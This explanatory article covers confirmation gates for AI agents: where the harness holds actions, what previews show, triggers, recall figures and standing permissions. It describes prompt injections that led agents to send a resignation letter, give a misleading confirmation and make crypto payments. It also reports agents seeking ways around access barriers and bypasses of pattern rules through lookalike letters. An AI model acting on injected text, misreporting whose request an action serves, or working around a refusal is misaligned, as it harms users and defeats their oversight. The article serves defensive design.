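# Confirmation of sensitive actions by AI agents: previews, stop controls and permissions that cannot be waived

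## What a confirmation gate is and why agents have one

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by operating software step by step, not only by writing text. Agents click through websites, send messages, buy things and change files. Most agents ask the user before taking some of these actions. A confirmation gate is the point where the software holds an agent's action until a person approves or declines it.

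The practice is close to standard. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found such approvals in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined as of April 2026. The other six also kept people involved, using written rules or limits the user sets in advance (such as which folders or networks the agent can access). The count doesn't measure whether the gates work, and the three researchers think current ones serve users badly.

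### Where the gate sits

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software around it, called the harness, executes the actions it requests. The harness can also refuse or delay those actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness turns the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which can take hundreds of rounds for a single user request.

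An agent that works on a screen follows the same cycle. The model receives a screenshot and proposes clicks and keystrokes, then the harness performs them and sends back a new screenshot. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a developer guide from the period of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, compares the harness to "the hands on the keyboard and mouse".

The agent observes, proposes an action, executes it and observes again. A confirmation gate goes between the proposal and the execution, before the action has changed anything. For example, in OpenAI's newer guide, written for GPT-6 Astra, the model's request for a click arrives with the status "completed", which means only that the model has finished writing the request. The application still has to carry out the click, and it can ask someone to confirm it first.

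Suppose a user tells an agent to book a table for six on Friday at eight and email the guests. The agent can open the restaurant's site and find a free table without asking, because looking at a calendar commits nobody to anything. The booking form then requires a name and a phone number. The *Computer use* guide counts typing personal data into a form as sending it, presumably because a page can read a field before anyone submits the form. The agent may therefore need to ask before filling it in, unless the user's request already covered this. It asks again before the click that makes the reservation. It can then look up the guests' addresses and write the email without interruption, but it stops for confirmation before sending it. OpenAI advises that an agent do all the safe work it can and "pause exactly when the next action would create external risk".

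OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how the pause works. Instead of executing the tool, the harness records an interruption and gives the application a list of pending actions and the run's saved state. The application shows the question to a person, records the answer and resumes the same run from that state. Because the application can store the state, the answer may come much later.

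Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, documents a system for developers in which a person can approve the action, approve it with changes (eight o'clock instead of seven), approve it and allow matching actions from then on, or reject it with a reason. The reason goes back to the model as another observation in the loop. If the person writes that this is the wrong Anna, the model proposes another email.

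Some confirmation gates are trained into the model rather than built into the harness. Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released as a research preview in January 2025, relied mainly on this kind of gate. After drafting an email, for example, the model would write a message asking the user whether to send it. This gate fails whenever the model doesn't ask. A gate in the harness works regardless of the model's judgment, but only for actions that someone marked in advance. It is also less reliable when one request contains several actions. OpenAI recommends that GPT-6 Astra write short programs to operate the screen, and one program can contain a series of clicks, so a harness that inspects each request has to find the sensitive click inside a script.

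### Three sources of harm

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied Operator's release, sorts the dangers by their source: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a mistake, or a hostile website. A confirmation gate helps much more in some of these cases than in others.

A confirmation gate does little to stop a harmful request, because the person who approves the action is the person who asked for it. Someone who has an agent reserve every table at a rival's restaurant under false names will approve each booking. To counter harmful requests, OpenAI instead trained Operator to refuse them, which the model did in 97% of an internal set of test cases. The company also blocked some websites outright and planned to monitor for abuse after release.

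A gate is well suited to catching mistakes, such as when the agent picks the Friday of the wrong week or the first Anna in the address book. Nobody wants these outcomes, and the user can recognize them at a glance. Wang and colleagues argue that better models will not entirely remove the need for gates, because some of the information that determines the right action never appears in the request. If the user knows two Annas and wrote only "Anna", even a more capable model cannot tell from the prompt which one the user meant. This argument seems right, but it supports asking about an unclear instruction more than routinely checking before every email.

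Prompt injection is text in a page, email or file meant to make the agent follow a stranger's instructions. The agent loop makes this possible because it feeds whatever the agent reads back to the model as input for the next step, so a restaurant review and the user's own request end up in the same stream of text. Developers train models to give the user's words priority, but attackers look for phrasings that defeat this learned tendency. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, lists the places where such text can appear on the web: malicious sites, third-party content embedded in a legitimate page, and user posts such as reviews.

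OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example. The company had trained a model to invent attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacking model placed an email in a user's inbox with instructions to write a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted email, followed its instructions, and resigned on the user's behalf without ever writing the reply.

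A confirmation gate before sending gives the user a chance to stop that letter. OpenAI was modest about the value of confirmations, calling them and its other protections against mistakes "speed bumps" for attackers. One of its own examples shows how a confirmation can mislead the user. A tester had planted an email that directed Operator to take a survey, and the user asked Operator only to check the inbox. Operator did stop and ask, which OpenAI presents as the safeguard working. But its question described the survey as something the user had requested, so a hurried user could easily have said yes.

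Attacks of this kind now appear on real web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports on searches for them by teams at Google and the security firm Forcepoint. Google scanned a public web archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

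Models have become much harder to fool. In December 2025 OpenAI thought prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, took the same view the following April. Then in July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 5 had made its largest safety gains as an agent in resisting it. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. Attacks on Operator had succeeded in 23% of 31 scenarios, and in 62% before OpenAI added any defenses, though OpenAI had picked those scenarios because earlier versions had failed them. The newer figures weaken the case for gates as a defense against hostile pages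 but don't remove it, because an attacker who can post the same text on thousands of pages gets far more than 15 attempts, and a payment can't always be reversed.

### The Operator test of 100 tasks

The historical case for gates rests largely on a small experiment in the Operator System Card. Before release, OpenAI ran the model with no safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled what it expected users to ask for, such as purchases and email management. It found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed 8 of them within a few minutes. The other 5 were to some degree irreversible, or possibly severe:

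- an email to the wrong recipient
- two cases in which the agent wrongly removed email labels in bulk
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- a wrong item in a food delivery order

These are clerical errors that involved no attacker. A confirmation gate would catch some more easily than others. If the confirmation names the recipient, the user can spot a misdirected email. The error in the medication reminder is harder to catch, because the user has no reason to object unless the confirmation shows the date. Removing labels neither deletes nor sends messages, so a rule that requires confirmation only for deletions and outgoing mail would not cover it.

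Five serious errors in a sample of 100 are also compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 11%, even if the prompts were typical of real use, which nobody could know before release.

OpenAI then estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by "approximately 90%". It did not explain its method or report measuring how attentively users read what the gate shows them. The share of harm that a gate prevents is roughly the share of harmful errors at which it fires, multiplied by the share of those that the user notices and stops. Operator asked for confirmation in about 92% of the test cases that called for it, so the gate would prevent about 92% of the harm if users caught every error they were shown, and 46% if they caught half. We can only guess whether OpenAI reasoned this way, but by this calculation a 90% reduction requires that users almost never click "yes" out of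 habit.

The test is also old. Operator's model completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work on which OpenAI put the human score at 72.4%. OpenAI shut down the version it had offered to developers on July 23, 2026, according to the documentation of Orgo, a supplier of virtual computers for agents. In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions such as unauthorized transactions. In OpenAI's internal test of computer use, Sol showed unintended behavior in 22.0% of cases and Astra in 2.4%, according to the developer site Tenten. That test is not a repeat of the one with 100 tasks, so the two sets of results don't show a trend, but 13% is surely out of date as an error rate for the best agents. The five serious errors are still useful as examples of what an agent can get wrong.

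### Four design choices

An agent shouldn't ask before every click, because each question takes some of the user's attention. Wang and colleagues point out that one instruction to a coding agent, to reorganize the part of a program that handles logins, can set off dozens of requests. The result is approval fatigue, in which users pay less and less attention to requests until they approve them without reading. Each added question may catch an error, but it also makes the user a little less likely to read the next one. Anyone who builds a gate has to make four decisions with this tradeoff in mind.

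One question is when an agent should ask for confirmation. This is easy to decide for making a booking or sending an email, but harder for entering a phone number in a form or removing labels in bulk.

The designer of a gate must also choose what to show in the preview, which is what the person sees about the action before deciding. The most important item is often the destination, meaning the site, account, person or file that the action will reach or change. The same gate could ask "Send the email?" or "Send this email to these five addresses?", but only the second preview lets the person notice that one address belongs to the wrong Anna.

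A gate protects the user only when the agent asks for confirmation. A user who notices the agent on the wrong restaurant's site also needs a stop control, which can halt the agent at any moment. According to Parker's December 2025 description, the agent in Chrome lists each step in a log as it works, and the user can pause it, take over or stop the task. For some steps, such as the final click on a payment page, the designer may prefer a hand-off, in which the agent stops and the user performs the step.

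The last choice is which confirmations the user may waive. A standing permission is an approval given once that covers later actions without a new question. It can be a per-site grant, which covers whatever the agent does on one website, or a category-level waiver, which covers one kind of action, such as uploading files. A user who books at the same restaurant every week will want one. Designers can also use an automatic reviewer, a second model that approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. They can also define non-waivable categories, which are kinds of action that the agent asks about every time, hands to the user or refuses, whatever standing permissions exist. Under the *Computer use* guide, the user must take the final step of a password change, even if they would rather leave it to the agent.

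## Deciding when the agent must ask

Designers of confirmation gates usually consider how much harm an action could do and how easily someone could reverse it. OpenAI used both criteria to write its policy for Operator in January 2025. It judged that buying the wrong pair of shoes, for example, would inconvenience and frustrate the user enough to require a safeguard before the purchase. It barred Operator from some tasks, such as trading stocks, because it considered them too risky even with a confirmation.

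Six everyday actions sort roughly like this:

| Action | What could go wrong | Reversing it | Ask first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a free table | Wasted time | Nothing to reverse | No |
| Put a pizza in a shopping cart | Wrong pizza in the cart | Remove it | No |
| Set a medication reminder | A missed dose | Seconds, if someone notices | Unclear |
| Pay for a food order | Lost money, wrong food | A refund, perhaps | Yes |
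| Send an email | Private matters reach a stranger | Rarely possible | Yes |
| Delete a photo album | Loss of the only copy | Only while the trash keeps it | Yes |

The two criteria sometimes conflict. Sending an email with a typo is irreversible but does almost no harm, so a gate based only on reversibility would require confirmation too often. The misdated medication reminder is the opposite case, because it takes seconds to correct but could do serious harm if nobody notices the mistake before the dose is due. That is probably why OpenAI counted it among the five serious errors in its test of 100 tasks, and not among the eight that were easy to reverse.

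Designers also classify the same action differently. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that always asks before uploading a file, because its designers class uploads as irreversible. OpenAI's current instructions for developers, which accompany its guide for GPT-6 Astra, let an agent upload a file without asking if the user's original request explicitly allowed it. Both positions make sense. Nobody can take back a file that a stranger has downloaded, but a user who wrote "upload my CV to this job site" has already given permission. So whether the user clearly asked for the action matters, as do harm and reversibility.

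Microsoft's prototype also asked before it put items in a shopping cart. Mozannar and colleagues had 12 people try it on three tasks at once, and half of them thought the cart question was needless. Participants did want to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Two said they would accept more questions than necessary to be sure that nothing important happened without them. The sample is small, but the complaint about the cart fits the two criteria well, because adding an unwanted item does little harm and can be undone with one click.

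### Triggers by action and by site

A trigger is the condition that makes the gate hold an action. It can depend on the action or on where the agent would take it, and Google uses both kinds in Chrome. As Parker described the design in December 2025, Chrome checks the agent's next site against a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as sites for banking or personal medical information. The agent needs the user's confirmation before going to a site on the list. The triggers based on actions cover purchases, payments, messages and other consequential steps on any site, but Google promises only that the agent "will try to pause" before these.

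The wording is cautious because recognizing a purchase is less reliable than comparing an address with a list. The comparison gives the same answer every time, and no text on the page can change it. Recognizing a purchase takes interpretation, because a button marked "Continue" may open another form or charge a card. Chrome can more reliably detect when the agent is about to sign in with a saved password, because the browser's password manager supplies the password and the model has no direct access to it.

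A list of sites misses a lab result in an ordinary email inbox and a small clinic that nobody thought to add. It also interrupts a user who only wants to know when the bank opens. If the user allows the visit, the list doesn't cover a transfer that the agent may attempt later, so a bank's site still needs triggers for specific actions.

Magentic-UI instead lets users list the sites that the agent may visit, and the agent must ask before opening any other. If someone forgets to add a site, the user gets an unnecessary question, which is safer than missing a necessary one, as happens when a site is left off Chrome's list. But the extra questions would make an agent tiresome for tasks like comparing hotels, where it may open dozens of unfamiliar sites.

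### Three ways to detect a sensitive action

**A model that follows a written policy.** OpenAI trained Operator to follow a single confirmation policy, which the company could change only by changing the model. It replaced this approach in March 2026. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a model trained to follow whatever confirmation policy is in its instructions. OpenAI writes a policy for high-risk actions, and developers can add their own. OpenAI can now correct a bad rule quickly, and a developer whose agent only files internal repair tickets can request fewer confirmations. OpenAI said the same method would let users make their own policy stricter, but it did not offer that option at the time.

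This approach lets the model use context, so it can often infer from the rest of the page that "Continue" will charge the card. But one misunderstanding can cause both the wrong action and the missing question. A model that mistakes "Continue" for a link to another form will click it without asking. A prompt injection can also make the model conclude that the user has already agreed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some idea of how much a written policy helps. OpenAI put agents to work in realistic office applications, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, and measured how often they caused an unintended outcome. Without a policy, GPT-5.6 Sol did so at a rate of 18.8%. With the policy in its instructions, the rate fell to 8.0%, and unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra went only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra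 seems to have learned most of its caution in training, which leaves the written policy less to do. (Tenten's figures for the two models are a little different, perhaps because OpenAI updated some of its evaluations later in September.)

**A separate model that judges each action.** Magentic-UI calls this its action guard. The developer first gives every type of action one of three labels. Scrolling a page is never irreversible, so the harness executes it at once. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the harness asks the user. Clicking a button may be irreversible, depending on the button, so the harness sends the proposed click and the history of the task to a second language model. That model's instructions contain four questions, in substance:

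- Could the action have real consequences for the user's safety or security?
- Could it cause changes that are irreversible or hard to undo?
- Does it affect privacy, the integrity of data or the state of the system?
- Could it significantly affect other people or outside organizations?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the user must approve the action. The judge must also require approval when the answer is unclear. It returns only "yes" or "no", so the user gets no reason.

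These questions are broad. Almost any click on a shop's website affects some outside organization a little, so a judge told to be cautious will ask too often. It can also ask too rarely. In one of the prototype's safety tests, the user told the agent to print all the system's environment variables, which are settings that often include secret keys. Under the judge's instructions, code that leaks information about the system needs approval. Yet the agent printed the variables, and Mozannar and colleagues record no request for approval. No keys leaked, but only because the agent was running in an isolated container that held none. When the user instead asked for a file containing a private login key, the agent asked for approval first.

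The judge may also read the attacker's text, since the task history can include what the agent found on a page. In Chrome, Google gives a comparable model only a description of the proposed action, without the page content. That model is harder to trick but has less information. It vetoes actions itself instead of referring them to the user, so it is discussed later with the automatic reviewers.

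**Fixed rules in the harness.** OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation*, the documentation of a toolkit for building software agents, describes rules that need no model. The harness compares each command with patterns such as `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and its contents without asking for confirmation. Other rules detect dangerous combinations, such as downloading a program and immediately running it. Each check rates the action as low, medium, high or unknown risk. With the recommended settings, the gate holds actions rated high or unknown risk and lets the rest through.

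A pattern matches the same commands regardless of the prompt. The rules for dangerous commands also check only what will run, so they don't flag an agent that lists a folder while reasoning that it should avoid `rm -rf`. But a pattern catches only what its author anticipated. OpenHands admits that a command can escape the rules if it contains Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, and that the rules ignore anything past 30,000 characters. Patterns can also be too broad. A sample rule in the documentation rates every command containing `rm -rf` as high risk, even one that deletes downloaded packages the program can fetch again in a minute, while the same deletion written in Python would get the default rating of low.

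Fixed rules are even less suited to clicks. With OpenAI's computer tool, a request to click arrives as a pair of coordinates, such as 405 across and 157 down. The coordinates don't identify the button, which could be "Show filters" or "Pay now". The harness would have to look up what is on the page at that point, and somebody would have to write rules for button labels.

OpenHands recommends combining fixed rules with a model's judgment and acting on the highest risk rating. A dangerous action then gets through only if every check misses it, but each check adds its own false alarms. Still, relying on the model's rating alone seems unwise. One demonstration in the documentation uses only an added request to try to get a harmless command rated as high risk, and an attacker could just as easily request a low rating.

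### Why the model's request is not permission

OpenAI states in its current instructions that "the model's request to act is not user permission." When a model wants to send an email, the harness receives a structured request with the recipient and the text. The request has the same form whether the user wanted the email, the model misunderstood, or a web page prompted the model to send it. If the model adds that the user has agreed, that proves nothing, because the model wrote that too.

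OpenAI therefore wants the application to check permissions before every action and to decide whether to execute it, ask the user or hand over control. The policy in the model's instructions supplements these checks but cannot replace them. OpenAI accepts only words the user typed as evidence of the user's wishes, not web pages, emails, PDFs or anything the user pasted in, however official they look. A pasted invoice that ends with "pay immediately" gives the agent no authority to pay unless the user also types an instruction such as "pay this invoice".

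The same reasoning applies after a refusal. In another test for the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI had agents run into a barrier during office work, such as an error message denying access. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that might have stopped many of these attempts. But an agent that looks for a way around an error message may also look for a way around a user's refusal. This tendency matters much less if the harness enforces the refusal.

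The model's own judgment is still useful because fixed rules miss unusual risks. A sensible design has the harness hold every sensitive action it can identify with certainty, such as a call to a payment tool, for the user's confirmation, and relies on the model for the rest.

### Scripts that contain many actions

Checking each action before it runs is simple when each request contains one action, but harder with the scripts GPT-6 Astra writes, which can include loops and conditions. In the restaurant example, a single script could fill in the booking form, click "Reserve" and then email five guests. The harness receives all of this as one request to run code.

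The easiest response is to ask the user before running any script. OpenAI's sample program prints the code and runs it only if the person types "yes". OpenAI calls this a "conservative demonstration" and tells developers that a real product needs rules for specific actions. Most people can't read code, and even a programmer can't always tell from a script what it will do. If the script clicks the first available table, the result depends on what the page shows at that moment. If it replies to every unread message, it may send two emails or two hundred.

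OpenAI's solution is to put the checks inside the functions that the script uses. If the script can send email only by calling a developer-written function named `send_email`, that function can pause and ask the user every time, however complicated the script is. The harness has to keep the script and the browser session alive while the user decides. If the model sends a plain list of clicks instead of code, the harness should stop before the first click that needs confirmation. If the user declines, the application must tell the model which steps ran and which did not. Otherwise the model might start over and repeat a completed step, such as booking a table.

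This works only if the script has no other way to perform the action. In OpenAI's browser setup, the script controls the page directly through Playwright, a library for automating browsers, so it can open a webmail site and click "Send" without calling `send_email`. The developer can prevent this by removing the general controls, which gives up much of the flexibility that makes code attractive, or by wrapping each of them in a check, which brings back the original problem of determining what a particular click will do. OpenHands has a similar gap, because a developer's program can call a tool directly and skip both the risk rating and the confirmation.

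### How often agents ask when they should

The usual measure of a confirmation trigger is recall, the share of needed confirmations that the agent requests. In January 2025, Operator's recall averaged 92% over 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published that July, reports 91.0% for Operator's successor. OpenAI thought the true figure was higher, because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. The agent was almost perfect on critical actions, which OpenAI also reported separately. OpenAI introduced a new version of the test in March 2026 and used it again in April for its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

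| Model | Date | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | Overall or general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | not separate | not separate | 92% |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| *New version of the test* | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Because the test changed, the rise from 91% to 0.94 isn't evidence of progress. The two cards from 2026 also don't specify what the scores measure. It is most likely recall, since the categories closely match those in the ChatGPT agent card, where OpenAI defines the measure as the percentage of the time that the agent correctly confirms before a relevant action.

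An agent with a general score of 0.94 can still often miss at least one confirmation in tasks that need several. If a task needs five and the agent has a 94% chance of requesting each, independently of the others, it requests all five in only about 73% of such tasks. The misses seem to fall mostly outside payments and important messages, where they would matter more.

Needless questions also don't lower recall, so an agent that asked before every click would score 1.00 even though it would frustrate its user. Precision, the share of the agent's questions that were necessary, would show this, but the confirmation scores in these cards don't include it. OpenAI does track unnecessary confirmations in ordinary ChatGPT traffic, where it groups them with deceptive behavior, but that setting differs from an agent working on a screen.

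OpenAI's office-work test of GPT-6 Astra, described above, counts bad outcomes instead of missing questions, which is closer to what users care about. Astra had perfect scores on financial confirmations, but in the office test it made unauthorized transactions at a rate of 4.3%, even with the confirmation policy in its instructions. The design of the test helps explain the difference. OpenAI made the office tasks adversarial, with many opportunities to pay for the wrong thing, so 4.3% is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary shopping. But the result does suggest that a score of 1.00 on the confirmation test doesn't carry over to confusing situations.

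### Disagreement about which actions are risky

Measuring recall requires knowing which confirmations were needed. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested this assumption on 125 actions by coding agents, such as installing a package or deploying a program to a test server. Three reviewers judged whether each action was safe, needed approval, or should be blocked. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.52.

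Kappa corrects for agreement by luck. The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two reviewers each call half of all actions risky. They would agree on about half of the actions by chance alone. If they actually agree on 76%, kappa is (0.76 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.52. Researchers commonly call a value around 0.5 moderate. Fleiss' version extends kappa to more than two reviewers.

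Turan states openly that the three reviewers were language models, not people, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly rule-abiding reviewer. The cautious and rule-abiding ones agreed fairly well (kappa 0.71). The pragmatic one agreed much less with either (0.42 and 0.47) and labeled 87 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one. Some disagreement was inevitable because Turan assigned the reviewers different attitudes to risk. Turan also chose mostly hard cases, including 54 ambiguous actions and 23 disguised ones, such as an encoded deletion command. So the 0.52 does not estimate how much real users disagree about ordinary actions. The result does illustrate how much the right trigger depends on the user's tolerance for risk, and the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI were split in much the same way.

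Turan's work also makes the severity criterion more exact by assigning penalty points to each kind of error. A needless question adds 1 point, running an action that needed approval adds 5, and running one that should have been blocked adds 50. Take an action that is either safe or should be blocked, and let *p* be the probability that it should be blocked. Running it adds 50*p* points on average, while asking adds 1 in either case, so the agent should ask whenever *p* is above 2%. If the action is instead either safe or merely needs approval, with *p* the probability that it needs approval, running it adds 5*p* on average and asking adds 1 − *p*. The threshold is then higher, at one in six (about 17%), because the possible harm is less severe.

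With these penalties, the policy with the lowest total penalty for a guard using Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was to ask about almost everything. The guard could catch every dangerous action only by also questioning nearly all of the safe ones. Turan acknowledges that the 50-to-1 ratio largely drives this result, and the actions were unusually hard. With easier cases or milder penalties, the guard would ask less. But any designer who sets a trigger for asking chooses such penalties, at least implicitly.

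### When to ask

OpenAI advises finishing the safe work first and asking just before the risky step. This helps because the details aren't known at the start of a task. A user who agrees to "May I book a table and email your guests?" has approved almost any restaurant, time and message. Just before the final click, all three are settled and the agent can include them in its request. Some tasks also end without a risky step, because no table is free, and then the agent never needs to ask.

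If the agent asks only at the last moment, the user may have forgotten the context, or may be away from the screen while someone else books the table. Many participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted to let the agent work in the background while they did something else, and two found it hard to regain context when they returned to a task. OpenAI partly addresses this by combining risky actions into one question if they are all imminent and well defined. An agent that has drafted five invitations can ask about all five together, but it shouldn't include a follow-up email that it will write only after the restaurant replies.

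Typing private data into a web page can disclose it before the form is submitted, because the page can run code at every keystroke. Search boxes use this to offer suggestions as the user types. Opening a link can also disclose private data. The browser sends the site the address it was given, so if the link's query contains the user's email address, the site has received it by the time the page appears.

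OpenAI treats opening such a link like typing the data into a form, so the agent should ask first unless the user's original request gave narrow and specific consent. Parker explains that Google adds a fixed check in Chrome that lets a model write only known public addresses, so this protection doesn't depend on the model asking. In the restaurant example, the agent should pause when it reaches the empty phone field. By then the click on "Reserve" is imminent and well defined, so one question can cover both the phone number and the click.

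## What the preview shows: the action, its destination and the data

When the agent stops at the empty phone field on the restaurant's site, the user may know little beyond what the preview shows. OpenAI tells developers that a request to share sensitive data should explain the action and its risk, and state what data the agent will share, who will receive it and why. Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025), a set of interface guidelines that Amazon Web Services last updated in September 2026, also recommends explaining whether the user can reverse the change, what happens if something goes wrong, and any long-term effects.

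A preview of the booking that followed both guides might contain this:

| What the user needs to know | In the booking |
|---|---|
| The exact action | Reserve a table for six on Friday, December 11, at 8 p.m. |
| The destination | The restaurant's name and the address of its site |
| The data that will leave | The user's name and mobile number |
| The reason | The form requires a phone number |
| Whether the user can undo it | Free cancellation until Thursday noon |
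| What happens on refusal | No booking, and the number stays private |

The reason is the least trustworthy part of the preview, because the model usually writes it. When Operator asked about the planted survey, the reason it gave was false.

The row on undoing matters because the same phrase can describe both a reversible and an irreversible action. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. The agent could move a thumbnail to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently. "Delete preview.png?" would be an accurate preview of either action. Cloudscape's sample request for a software release is more useful because it states that traffic will move to the new version over about 10 minutes and that the user can go back to the old one for 24 hours. For the irreversible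 deletion of a single item, Cloudscape recommends making the user type a confirmation phrase before the "Allow" button works.

Cloudscape's guidance on refusal mostly covers what the agent says afterwards. The agent acknowledges the refusal ("Got it, skipping that step"), or reports that nothing ran if nobody answers in time. It would also help to tell the user beforehand what declining will do, at least when part of the task is already done. Otherwise, someone who declines to send the invitations might assume that this also cancels the table reservation.

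### One email in three previews

Suppose a user writes, "Send Anna the guest list and tell her dinner is at eight." The user means a friend, Anna Moreau. The agent picks Anna Keller, a lawyer in the same address book, writes "seven" instead of "eight", and attaches last year's list. The gate holds the email, and the designer could present it in any of these ways:

1. "Send email?"
2. "I'll send Anna the guest list and let her know when dinner starts."
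3. The email itself:
   - To: `anna@keller-law.example`
   - Text: "Hi Anna, dinner on Friday is at seven. I've attached the guest list."
   - Attachment: `guests-2025.xlsx`, with a button to open it

| Error | "Send email?" | Model's summary | Full email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recipient | Missed | Missed | Visible in the address |
| Altered text | Missed | Missed | Visible in the text |
| Wrong file | Missed | Missed | Visible in the file name |
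| Right file name, wrong contents | Missed | Missed | Visible only if the user opens the file |

The summary looks correct because it omits the details that are wrong, and the model has no reason to include them because it hasn't detected the errors. A summary with Anna's surname and the hour would have exposed two of the errors, but whether those details appear depends on how the model words it. Summaries are still quick to read and good for catching larger misunderstandings, such as when the user wanted only a draft.

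The last row of the table is a problem even for a careful reader. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the totals. A prompt injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but the email would include what the user had ruled out. To notice this, the user has to open the file or learn how the agent made it.

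### What people approve when they see more

Hossain and colleagues tested four previews on 80 volunteers, 20 for each preview. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| Preview | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
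| The same facts, plus a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the statement of the consequence begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It links to the log entries that support it and leaves the user to decide whether the email breaks the rule.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The third preview added both the user's instructions and the log, so the experiment can't show which helped more. The volunteers were also judging invented tasks. A real user would remember at least some of their own instructions, so the simpler previews might do better in practice.

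The benefit of the consequence statement itself is uncertain. After adjustment, people who saw it approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people who saw only the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, each group approved 7 of 30. To produce the statement, Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files the agent made from which others. In a separate test, it detected 107 of 120 violations. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so nobody yet knows how many people would notice a wrong one.

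Fuller previews also take longer. At the median speeds in this experiment, 40 requests would take about 11 minutes with the short description and 22 minutes with the consequence statement. The extra time seems worthwhile for payments and emails to strangers, but not for every command a coding agent runs.

### Screenshots, commands, diffs and plans

Wang and colleagues compared what agent products showed users at the moment of approval as of April 2026. ChatGPT's custom actions and the agent Manus showed little more than the question "Allow this action?" Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showed the raw command by default, and the changed lines for file edits. Some products started with a summary that the user could expand. The most informative previews were for less common requests, such as approval of a file edit or a whole plan. The most common request, to run a single command, usually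 came with one line of text.

| Form | What it shows well | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The page in a form anyone can recognize | Fields out of view, and what a button does |
| Command | The exact instruction to the computer | What the instruction will change |
| Diff | The lines that will change in a file | What the changed program will do when it runs |
| Plan | The overall approach | Details that nobody knows yet |
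| Batch | Several actions side by side | One bad item in a long list |

A screenshot is probably the best preview for someone who doesn't program. For a restaurant booking, the restaurant's logo and the selected date are easy to check. But the site controls what appears in the screenshot, and a button's label may not reveal what the button does. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft prototype by Mozannar and colleagues, animates the agent's browser actions, so a user who is watching sees a live preview of the next step.

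They also show a plan before the agent starts, as a list of steps in plain language that the user can edit and must accept. They considered writing the plan as a program, which would allow more complicated plans but would be harder for users to understand. In one of their examples, an agent buying a laptop charger plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only the manufacturer officially sells it and corrects the step. Correcting the mistake at this stage saves more time than catching it in a preview of the final purchase. However, the plan can't include the price or the delivery date, because the agent hasn't found them yet, so accepting it amounts to a standing permission for details the user hasn't seen.

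A diff lists the lines that an edit removes from a file and the lines it adds. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give an example that shows how much easier this can be to read than a command. A user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in one file. Codex asked for approval of a script that checked whether the file existed, edited it with a text-processing tool and then searched it for both words. As a diff, the same change would have looked like this:

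```
- hello
+ replaced
```

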